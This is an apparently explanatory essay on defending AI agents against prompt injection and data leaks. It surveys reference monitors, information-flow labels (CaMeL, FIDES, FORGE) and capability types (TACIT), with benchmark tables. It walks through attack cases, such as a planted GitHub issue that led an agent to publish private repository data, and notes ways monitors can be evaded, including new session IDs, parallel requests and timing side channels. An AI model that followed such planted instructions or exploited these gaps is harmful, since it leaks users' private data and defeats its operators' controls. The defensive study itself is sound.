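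Calls can also combine to do harm when no money is involved. An agent with permission to look up customers' addresses and reply publicly to reviews could post a customer's address in a reply. Banning either call outright would stop the agent from doing its job.

In May 2025, two researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated a leak of this kind through the official MCP server of GitHub, which hosts public and private software repositories. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers filed one that contained instructions for an agent. The account's user then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, read the private repositories, and published some of their contents in a proposed code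 change on the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

Nobody had tampered with the tools, and the user's credentials covered every call. Claude Desktop, the client in the test, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many choose "Always Allow". This attack needs all three parts of what Simon Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out.

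Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. A gateway could enforce that by recording which repository the agent used first. The rule would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop an agent from copying a bug fix from one of its user's repositories to another.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), by the Cornell computer scientist Schneider, explains why rules against leaks tend to have this drawback. Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop the program before it takes a forbidden one. Anderson's reference monitor is one such mechanism. A gateway that refuses a call and lets the agent continue is another, because Schneider treats replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as much the same as stopping the program.

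Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far in one run. It has no information about the future or about other runs that might have happened. Schneider shows that it can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

- The policy judges each run by itself.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- A run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

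Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens.

A cap on total refunds is a safety property. Suppose the shop allows $2,000 per session. The record of one session is enough to work out the total, the session breaks the cap at one particular refund, and no later refund can bring the total back down. The monitor only has to remember one number. When a new refund arrives, it applies this rule:

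`if total + amount ≤ 2000, allow and set total := total + amount; otherwise refuse`

If the shop instead capped net refunds at the end of the day, the policy would fail the second condition, because a total that was too high at noon could fall back under the cap by evening as staff reversed some payments. A monitor could enforce only the stricter rule that the total never exceeds the cap.

Basin and colleagues (2012) classify history-based access rules in general as safety properties. A promise to eventually pay every valid claim is not a safety property, because the payment may still come no matter how long a customer has waited.

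### Why leaks are harder to define

Suppose an agent reads a customer's record and then posts "Sorry about the kettle" under a review. If it would have posted the same words whatever the record contained, it has leaked nothing. But if it posts "Sorry about the kettle" to customers who have complained before and "We apologise for the kettle" to everyone else, anyone who knows the pattern can tell from the reply whether the customer has complained before, which is private. An agent of either kind can produce exactly the same run, with the same record and the same reply, so you can only tell them apart if you know what each would have posted had the record been different.

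Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a theory for policies of this sort. They call the record of one run a trace. An ordinary policy, or trace property, is a set of acceptable traces. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is the set of all the traces it can produce. One of their examples is a definition of secure information flow by Zdancewic and Myers. A system with the set of traces *T* meets it if

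`for all t and t′ in T:  t[0] =L t′[0]  ⇒  t ≈L t′`

Here *t*[0] is the state in which a run starts. The symbol =L means that a person with access only to public information can't distinguish two states, and ≈L means the same for two whole runs. Two runs that look alike to the public at the start must look alike throughout, whatever the private data. A language model that chooses its words partly at random would fail this test even if it had no secrets. Clarkson and Schneider also give definitions that tolerate randomness, but these still compare one run with another.

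A monitor of Schneider's kind can't make that comparison, but it can enforce a stricter rule that excludes the leaks along with some harmless runs. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks all sends in the second. In the shop, the equivalent rule would forbid public replies once the agent has read a customer's record. It would block the leak of the address, but also a "Sorry about the kettle" that the agent would have posted anyway.

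Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow all enforce a stricter policy of this sort instead. A policy that permits no runs would prevent every leak, so the practical question is how much harmless work a rule refuses.

Databricks, a data-software company, offers a rule like Schneider's for documents in Google Drive. By default, an agent may write only to documents that it created in the current session. After it reads a document that the operator lists as confidential, it may not write to any document, since it could copy confidential material into a less protected file.

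### Rules about earlier calls

In 2026, Amazon's AgentCore gateway added support for Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. According to InfoQ, the Dogwood interpreter first evaluates a condition against the record of past events and adds the result to the request's context. Cedar then evaluates the request as usual.

For each tool call, the gateway can record up to three kinds of event. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, it records a request when the policy authorises a call, a response when the tool succeeds, and an error when the policy denies the call or the tool fails. Adapted from AWS's example for bank transfers, the shop's cap could look like this:

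```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundDesk___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-2:123456789012:gateway/shop"
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum refund for (refund: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"RefundDesk___process_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.amount: refund
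        } && tp(moment)))) == spent
    && spent > 2000
};
```

The rule adds up the amounts in the session's refund requests over the past 24 hours, including the current one, and forbids the current refund if the sum exceeds $2,000. The permit for refunds of up to $500 stays in place.

| Refund requested | Total with this refund | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $450 | $450 | Allow |
| $450 | $900 | Allow |
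| $450 | $1,350 | Allow |
| $450 | $1,800 | Allow |
| $450 | $2,250 | Deny |
| $200 | $2,000 | Allow |

The denied refund counts as an error, not a request, so it uses none of the budget, and a later $200 refund still fits. If the attacker keeps asking for $450, the shop loses $1,800 instead of $5,400.

The rule needs the word `request` because an agent can send several calls before any of them finishes. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers, where an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because there are no responses yet to add up. A rule that adds up requests denies the third. The shop's twelve refunds would also get past a cap that adds up responses if the agent sent them together.

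Other rules have to check earlier responses. AWS's documentation includes a single-use approval, which permits a transfer only if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. The rule can't check for earlier requests instead, because the current request would match and block itself. But it has the same weakness as a cap on responses. If an agent gets one approval and sends two transfers at once, neither has completed when the gateway checks the other, so by the rule's logic both go through. As with duplicate refunds, the remedy is a single database transaction in the refund service.

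Dogwood can also require one call before another. In AWS's example, an agent may transfer money only to an account that an earlier lookup in the session returned, so it can't send money to an account number it made up. The shop could require the agent to look up an order before refunding it. This would catch a made-up order number, but the planted review could include an instruction to look up order B-2002 first.

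#### Whose history is it?

Each of these rules covers only one session. The client chooses the session's ID and sends it with every request, and a new ID starts a new history with a total of zero. AWS warns that such limits don't restrain a caller who controls the ID. If the shop runs the client, the model can't change the ID by writing text. But if the shop starts a new session for each customer conversation, each conversation has its own $2,000 budget, and an attacker can open several. The refund service receives every refund, so a cap across all conversations belongs there.

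According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a condition can look back at most 24 hours, so the gateway can't enforce a weekly cap. When the shop adds or updates a history rule, the gateway ends the open sessions governed by such rules. New sessions start with empty histories, so a change at midday would give every agent a fresh budget. But a client can't escape the rules by leaving out the session ID, because the gateway then rejects the request.

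The shop also loses some of the automated analysis that made Cedar attractive. That analysis doesn't support history conditions, so it can't find a cap that never applies. Permission decisions also depend on the event log, so anyone who runs Dogwood outside AWS has to supply trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and keep each customer's history separate.

#### Steps that are not calls

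A gateway applies its rules only when the agent makes a call, and some procedures go wrong between calls. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives the example of a telephone company whose agents must diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and check the result. An agent can skip one of these steps without proposing a change that the gateway would check.

Kang and colleagues turned each company's policy into a flowchart. Before each of the agent's replies to the customer, a second language model finds where the agent is in the flowchart and reminds it of the first step it has missed. With these reminders, GPT 5.4 completed 61% of the telephone-company tasks in tau²-bench on all four attempts, up from 19%. With a guard that checked only proposed changes, it completed 20%. The reminders improve the agent's work but don't set a boundary, because an agent that ignores one and immediately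 repeats a forbidden change gets it through.

### Tracking what a call depended on

A rule that blocks public replies for the rest of a session is crude when several agents share the session. If one agent reads a customer's record, the rule stops another from answering a review, even if the second agent has received nothing from the first. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that distinguishes this case from one where information did pass between the agents. FORGE first circulated as PCAS, according to Yu and colleagues.

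FORGE keeps a graph of events, which include messages, tool calls and tool results. It draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and a model's message depends on everything in the conversation that the model received. Policies are rules in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. For the shop, a rule against leaks could look like this:

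```
Outside(e) :- ReviewText(e).
Outside(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Outside(d).

Private(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Private(d).

Deny(a) :- PublicReply(a), Outside(a), Private(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second line makes an event count as influenced from outside if it depends on another event that does, however many steps back the review was. Take an agent that follows a planted instruction to publish an address:

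1. The agent reads the reviews, and FORGE marks the result as outside text.
2. The agent looks up an order, and FORGE marks the result as a customer record.
3. The model writes a message that proposes a public reply. Both results were in its input, so the message depends on both.
4. FORGE derives `Outside` and `Private` for the reply, then `Deny`, and blocks it.

An agent that had read only the reviews or only the customer's record could still reply. The rule allows the second case because it is meant to stop attacks and doesn't cover honest mistakes. Deleting `Outside(a)` from the last line would cover both attacks and honest mistakes, but it would also refuse more replies.

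To build the graph, FORGE needs the messages that went into the model before each call, which a plain gateway never receives. It gets them by adding its own code to the agent's software around each model request and tool call. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a denied action never runs, provided this code intercepts every relevant action and records the dependencies correctly. Like any check in the client, the code works only if none of the agent's tools can bypass or alter it.

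In a small test, Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent to summarise an outside document that contained planted instructions. When only a prompt forbade leaks, the agent emailed top-secret data to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it never emailed the data, and it still completed all five harmless tasks under each of three set-ups.

The graph also helps with approvals. In a medical system with several agents, each new agent session needed its own approval before querying a drug database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, because blocked agents asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers with FORGE were still correct.

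FORGE helps less with ordinary customer service. Yu and colleagues report that the first version raised success from 58% to 98% on six selected tasks from tau²-bench. But on the full task sets, average success across three leading models of early 2026 rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the online shop.

### Labels that travel with the data

In FORGE's graph, a model's message depends on everything the model has received. For a single agent with one long conversation, this is hardly more precise than a rule about the whole session. Two systems from 2025 track dependencies more precisely by keeping most data away from the model that chooses the calls.

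#### CaMeL

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on Willison's proposal to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends the system, describes how it works. Suppose a supervisor asks the shop's agent to email the product team a list of the faults that reviewers report. The planning model reads only this request and writes a short program, roughly as follows:

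```python
reviews = get_reviews("kettle")
faults = ask_quarantined_model("List the reported faults", reviews)
send_email("products@shop.example", faults)
```

1. An interpreter runs the first line and attaches two tags to the reviews. One records their source, and the other records who may read them.
2. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and returns a list. The interpreter stores the list as a variable with tags of its own.
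3. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks a policy against the tags on each argument. The address came from the supervisor. The list came from public reviews, so the product team may read it.

A planted instruction to refund order B-2002 can make the list wrong, but it can't cause a refund, because the program has no line that issues one and the planning model never reads the review. If the program had instead tried to put a customer's address in a public reply, the tag listing who may read the address would have shown that the public may not.

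Sometimes the untrusted text has to supply an address. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a quarantined model extracts a recipient from an email. An injected instruction can't change the subject or body of the outgoing message, but the recipient stays marked as untrusted, and a policy has to specify whether to accept it. The paper also proves, for its own small programming language, that changing untrusted data can't change any value the program treats as trusted. This is the kind of guarantee Clarkson and Schneider describe, since it compares runs with different inputs. Because it is proved for the language, nobody has to observe those other runs.

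CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's dynamic types, exceptions and ability to inspect itself make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every attack for some models in its 2025 tests. In its headline result, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Across six model set-ups, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

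#### FIDES

A program written before anyone has read the data suits a request whose steps are clear from the start. It is harder to write one for "deal with today's complaints", where the steps depend on what the complaints contain. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planning model choose one call at a time:

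1. A tool returns its result with labels on the individual fields. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.
2. If a field has a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the field in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
3. The model proposes a call and may use the name as an argument.
4. FIDES substitutes the stored value, with its label, and checks the call against the policy.
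5. If the model needs to know something about a hidden value, it can have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can limit the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options.

When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If support and warehouse staff may read one document, and support staff and buyers may read another, only support staff may read a summary of the two.

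Costa and colleagues use two main policies. One allows a call with serious consequences only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The other allows a call to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it. This second policy doesn't stop an injected instruction from causing a call, but it limits what that call can reveal.

A policy may deliberately accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because a single bit is too small to hold an instruction. The attacker still controls that bit, so if the shop refunds whenever the isolated model answers yes to "Does this message report a broken item?", an attacker can get a refund by sending a false complaint.

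FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data. If an agent uses a private record to choose between two harmless public actions, an observer can learn something about the record from the choice. Costa and colleagues decided not to prevent this, reasoning that it would essentially mean banning any call with a public effect after any call that might read a secret. Such a ban would be much like Schneider's rule about files and messages.

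Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 attacks. With label checks, neither the ordinary agent nor FIDES carried out any, after the researchers reviewed cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. The table shows how many tasks each completed when nobody attacked.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
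| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables restored some of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel, where GPT-4o often used the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the refusals were intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

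The security result depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A shop has no list of the fields attackers will use, so it must work out which fields an outsider can write to.

Palumbo and colleagues later ran FIDES's policy inside FORGE and compared it with a policy of their own. Their policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether each important argument came from an acceptable source, so it can allow a call even after the agent has read untrusted text. All four agents in this table used GPT-4o and were shown the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

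| Additional defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Remove unneeded tools | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE's own policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The test used AgentDojo's standard agent without the FIDES planner, which hides data in variables. That planner is the main remedy for the useful work lost under the label policy, so the test shows the loss without it. Even FORGE's own policy reduced useful work by 21 points. Removing unneeded tools reduced it by only 10 points and stopped most of the attacks, so it may be the better choice for a shop whose refund service already limits the damage.

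### What the model did with what it read

A plain gateway receives both the tool results sent to the agent and the agent's later calls, so it could store each address that a lookup returns and search public replies for it. This would catch an address the model had copied exactly, but not one it had translated, spelled out in words or split between two replies.

The model reads the result and writes the reply, and there is no precise way to trace which parts of its input shaped its output. FIDES therefore gives a model's response the combined label of everything the model received. After one untrusted review enters the planning model's conversation, every later call the model proposes counts as untrusted, even calls unrelated to the review. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) says that both CaMeL and FIDES keep such text out of the planning model's context. They can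 track a value exactly while ordinary code passes it between tools, but not when a model has to read it.

Costa and colleagues mention another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, that estimates which messages influenced a response. The model then writes the response again with only those messages in its input, so the new version needs only their labels. For the kettle review, the agent could draft a public apology after looking up the order, then write it again from the review alone. This takes another run of the model, but the second draft can't reveal an address that wasn't in the input for that run.

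## Can richer types carry the missing information?

A customer's home address and an apology for a broken kettle are both strings, so a gateway can't tell them apart by type. CaMeL and FIDES distinguish them by labelling data while the agent runs. Another approach is to give them different types, so that before a program runs, a compiler can reject it if it would post the address. Types can also restrict what the agent reads. If a product review reaches the agent as a score from 0 to 10, an attacker can't write an instruction in it. Researchers have built systems of both kinds.

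### Capabilities

Hardy's answer to the confused deputy problem was the capability. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral dissertation, describes how programs can use capabilities for all of their permissions. In Miller's model, a capability is a reference to anything other than plain data. A reference to an object identifies the object, grants permission to use it and provides the means of reaching it, and no program can have one of these without the others.

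The text "A-1001" only names an order. The model could write "B-2002" just as easily, so the refund service needs a separate check. Suppose instead that the shop's website runs this line when a customer opens a chat from an order's page:

`val desk = RefundDesk(order = "A-1001", limit = 500)`

The website then passes `desk` to the agent's program, which can call `desk.refund(40, "Arrived cracked")`. The program can't create its own desk, and `refund` has no argument for the order number, so the program can't request a refund on B-2002.

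Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare this with the more common access list, which is attached to a file or service and lists its permitted users. With an access list, a program names the resource and the system then looks up the program's permission. With capabilities, a customer at Tymshare would have passed the compiler a reference to an output file instead of a name. The customer had no reference to the billing records and so could not have passed one.

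Capabilities also limit how permissions spread. Miller allows only four ways for an object, Bob, to get a reference to another object, Carol:

- Bob had the reference from the start.
- Bob created Carol.
- Alice, who already had the reference, created Bob and built it in.
- Alice, who has references to both, sent Bob the reference to Carol in a message.

If no chain of references connects two groups of objects, none can ever form. By following the references an agent's program starts with, the shop can therefore work out the most the program could ever reach, even without knowing anything about its code.

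A plain reference grants full and permanent access, which is often too much. Miller presents a remedy that Redell described in 1974, an intermediary called a caretaker. Alice gives Bob a reference to the caretaker, which forwards Bob's messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Other intermediaries forward only certain messages. The refund desk, for example, forwards only refunds on a single order to the payment service. The shop could switch the desk off when the chat ends.

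A language model only produces text, so it can't hold such a reference itself. The shop could give the model a secret token instead, but then anyone who got the model to repeat the token would have the permission too. But a model can write a program, and the software that runs it can choose which references the program starts with.

References alone don't prevent leaks. A program allowed to use references to both the customer's record and the shop's review page can read the customer's address and post it in a review. Preventing that requires a rule about how the program may use the two references together.

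### TACIT

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, add such rules to the types of a programming language. Their system, TACIT, is an MCP server on which an agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. It handles each program in four steps:

1. The model sends the program as a string argument in a tool call.
2. The Scala compiler checks the program, including which capabilities each value can use.
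3. If the program passes, the server runs it. The program can reach files, the network and other software only through TACIT's library.
4. The server returns the output. If the program failed the check, the server returns the compiler's errors, and the model can correct the program and try again.

This tool would look as dangerous as `run_command` to an ordinary gateway, because its one string can hold any program. TACIT can check that string because the language's restricted "safe mode" prevents a program from hiding a capability from the compiler. It bans features that would allow this, such as unchecked type conversions and reflection, which lets a program look up parts of itself by name while it runs.

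#### Sealing a secret

The compiler records which capabilities a function can use as part of the function's type.

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | Turns text into a number and can't use any capability |
| `String ->{reviews} Int` | May also use the capability `reviews` |
| `String => Int` | May use any capability |

TACIT wraps a secret in a container called `Classified`. Its central method looks like this:

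```scala
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`T` is the type of the secret. A program can't take the secret out. It can only give `map` a function, which `map` applies to the secret before sealing the result in a new container. The shop's agent might try both of these:

```scala
val address: Classified[String] = customers.addressFor("A-1001")

address.map(a => a.toUpperCase)     // compiles
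address.map(a => reviews.post(a))   // does not compile
```

The first function only changes the letters to capitals, so its type is `String -> String`. The second uses `reviews` to post to the review page, so the compiler infers the type `String ->{reviews} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns nothing useful. `map` accepts only functions that use no capabilities, so the compiler rejects the program. It would also reject a function that wrote the address to a file or sent it over the network.

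The agent can't read the address by printing it either, because its output shows `Classified(****)` while the user's screen shows the real text. In one of Odersky and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract and, in the next turn, for the summary's length, and only the user can see the two answers.

This prevents a leak that FIDES does not, in which an agent reveals a secret by choosing between two harmless public actions. A TACIT program can examine the secret only inside `map`, where it can't take any public action. But the agent also can't act on what the secret contains. If the shop sealed its customers' complaint histories, the agent could not use them to decide whether to pay a refund.

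A Schneider-style monitor observes one run at a time, whereas the compiler checks the whole program and so can rule out a leak on every run. But the compiler also rejects some harmless programs. If a function inside `map` writes "address processed" to a log, the compiler rejects it because the log is a capability, even though the message reveals nothing about the address.

When a task requires reading the secret, TACIT can use a second model that the operator trusts, typically one running on the operator's own machine. The `chat` function sends this model sealed text and seals the reply. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, the trusted model can also write new code after reading the secret, and the compiler enforces the same restrictions on that code.

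A sealed address is useful only if some tool accepts it. To send a replacement kettle, the shop would need a shipping function that takes a `Classified[String]`. Whoever writes that function decides where the address may go, and the compiler can't check whether that decision is good.

#### A permission that ends with its block

TACIT grants access to files for the length of one block of code. A program might try to keep the access for longer:

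```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/returns") { files =>
  () => files.access("A-1001.txt").read()
}
```

This block returns a function that would read the file later, after the permission should have ended. The function uses `files`, so its type must mention `files`. But `later` is outside the block, where `files` doesn't exist, so the compiler can't give `later` a valid type and rejects the program. The block may return the file's text, because text is not a capability.

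The shop could use the same pattern for refunds, so that a desk opened for one complaint couldn't stay open for the next. Types don't cover everything, so TACIT's library checks at run time that each path lies inside the requested folder. The agent's program names that folder, so the shop still has to decide which folders to allow.

Checking a whole program in advance also prevents type errors from leaving work half done, as Zhao and colleagues demonstrate with an account balance. If the first line of a program subtracts 50 and the second contains a type error, the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs, so the balance stays the same. With separate tool calls, the first would have gone through before the error was caught. A failure while the program is running can still leave the work half done.

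#### What the operator has to trust

TACIT treats the agent's model as a possible attacker, so its guarantee doesn't depend on that model's training, but it does depend on the compiler, the library, the software that runs the programs and the trusted local model. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines, short enough for people to review. The Scala compiler is much larger, which is in tension with Anderson's requirement that a check be small enough to verify.

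Researchers have a computer-checked proof that the core of the type system is sound, but nobody has yet proved the guarantees of safe mode as a whole. Capability tracking is also still experimental in Scala. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves more, with computer-checked theorems that cover the interpreter that calls the model, but its language is far smaller than Scala.

### Testing TACIT

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords and confidential reports. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, a malicious user asked for the secrets, either openly or by posing as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator dealing with an emergency. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets sealed and once with them as ordinary strings.

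| Model | Secrets | No leak, planted instructions | No leak, malicious users | No leak, all 131 | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sealed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 100% | 81.8% | 98.5% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Sealed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain | 97.5% | 27.3% | 91.6% | 88.3% |

Without the types, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks were to malicious users, so no defence against planted text would have prevented them.

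The perfect scores follow from the design, because an agent that never receives a secret can't repeat it. The trials were still useful for finding holes in the implementation, and some of the planted instructions included ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. The types probably contributed less to the rise in Claude's completed tasks. With plain secrets, Claude often ran out of time, and sometimes it noticed an attack and stopped to warn the user.

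#### The cost of writing typed programs

Odersky and colleagues also compared Scala programs with ordinary tool calls on tau²-bench, averaging ten runs of each task.

| Model | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Shop, tool calls | Shop, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

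The agents did slightly better with Scala in every case. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer structure of the results and the compiler's error messages. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

LACUNA's results are much less encouraging. On four sets of tau²-bench tasks, DeepSeek's newer V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. On the shop's tasks alone, the figures were 58.8% and 80.9%. Zhao and colleagues call the overall result "on par" with tool calling, but 14 points is a large loss. The compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs the model wrote for the shop, whereas in TACIT's tests at most 8% of programs needed another attempt. The model has a harder job in LACUNA, because the code it writes also controls what the agent does next, and the test ran with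 the model's reasoning switched off. Even with a newer model, an operator can't assume that an agent will do as well with typed code as with ordinary tool calls.

Neither tau²-bench comparison measures how sealing data affects performance, because in TACIT's version of the benchmark, functions such as `getUserDetails` return the customer's details as ordinary values. AgentDojo gives a better idea of that effect, because Odersky and colleagues sealed the emails, files, reviews and similar data that an attacker might have written. They then compared the share of tasks their agents completed with the published figures for CaMeL.

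| Model and system | Banking | Office work | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

One attack out of 1,926 succeeded against TACIT, and one against CaMeL. In TACIT's case, a user had asked the agent to book a hotel. The agent booked the right one but quoted its reviews, in which the attacker had recommended a different hotel, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' task completion rates comparable. That is fair for banking, but with o4-mini, TACIT's completion rate was 28 percentage points lower than CaMeL's on office tasks and 21 points lower on Slack tasks.

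#### What TACIT leaves out

TACIT isn't designed to make the agent's work correct. If the agent's program has access to both of the customer's orders and refunds $40 on the toaster instead of the kettle, the program still type-checks.

It also does not cover timing. An agent could give `map` a function that runs for a long time if the address begins with an A and finishes at once otherwise. The agent would learn one bit about the address by measuring the delay, and it could repeat the process for the next bit.

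External commands leave a wider gap. TACIT can let a program run listed commands, but they run outside Scala, where the compiler can't control them. Odersky and colleagues advise keeping the list short and running the commands in a sandbox. `run_command` would need the same precautions behind TACIT as behind any other gateway.

### Types on what the agent reads

TACIT lets an agent process text that it can't read. But an agent often has to decide what to do because of something a stranger wrote. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let it do so by restricting the form in which the information arrives. A quarantined model, like CaMeL's, reads the untrusted text. It may return only these types to the model that chooses the agent's actions:

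- whole numbers
- numbers with a fractional part
- true or false
- one of a fixed list of choices

A result may combine several of these. For a kettle review, the shop might define this form:

```json
{ "fault": "cracked", "severity": 7, "buyer_wants_refund": true }
```

The planted review can still take over the quarantined model. But the form has no field that could hold the sentence about refunding order B-2002, so the agent never receives it. For `fault`, the shop writes the choices in advance, so an attacker can pick one but can't add any. Jacob and colleagues also keep lists short, because a long list of numbers could spell out a message, one number per letter.

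They tested the idea on three agents. The first shops in WebShop, a simulated online store with about 1.2 million products. An attacker adds text to a review of the right product, claiming that the product is a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page. In the protected version, the quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The agent receives the number of reviews and the median of each score.

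The second agent arranges meetings by email and has access to its user's calendar. The attacker is the person it is emailing, who asks for the week's calendar entries. The quarantined model turns the emails into a list of proposed times, which must come from a fixed set of slots. It also stores a description of the meeting in a variable that the agent can put in the calendar but can't read.

The third agent fixes bugs in software, and the attacker adds a request to the bug report for an extra file. This one needed a more elaborate design:

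1. The quarantined model reads the report, explores the code and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious places, each given as a file number and line numbers.
2. A planning model that has never read the report examines those places in a clean copy of the code and writes three possible plans.
3. A judge that has read the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
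4. The agent carries out that plan on another clean copy.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are about what one would expect, since the attacker's words never reach the agent. The effects on ordinary work are more informative. Emails about a meeting can mostly be reduced to a list of times, so the meetings agent lost nothing it needed. A bug report often explains in words what the software should have done, and line numbers can't convey that. On 180 bugs, the protected agent fixed 42 fewer than the unprotected one.

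The shopping result doesn't show that two scores per review are enough for a shopper who cares what the reviewers said. The WebShop benchmark has no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some. WebShop scores the agent on whether it buys a product with the features and price the user asked for, and the agent could mostly learn those from the product's own page.

### Why false data still gets through

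Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their threat model, and no choice of types would have stopped it. A type is a set of allowed values, which can include false values as well as true ones. If the kettle is fine but an attacker gets the quarantined model to return `severity: 10`, 10 is as valid an integer as the correct value.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in an agent that uses websites. Its software hides reviews, comments and other outside content behind labelled boxes. The agent can ask a quarantined model a question about any box and choose the type of the answer, which may also be a date. The paper assumes that an attacker can make the quarantined model return any answer of the chosen type.

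Suppose the agent judges a kettle by the median severity in its reviews, and seven honest buyers gave 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. One planted 10 would move the median only from 3 to 3.5, but eight would move it to 10. Nikolić and colleagues have the quarantined model read each review separately, so an instruction in one review can't change the scores of the others. An attacker therefore needs a large share of the reviews to control the result, which may not be hard to get in a shop where anyone can post them.

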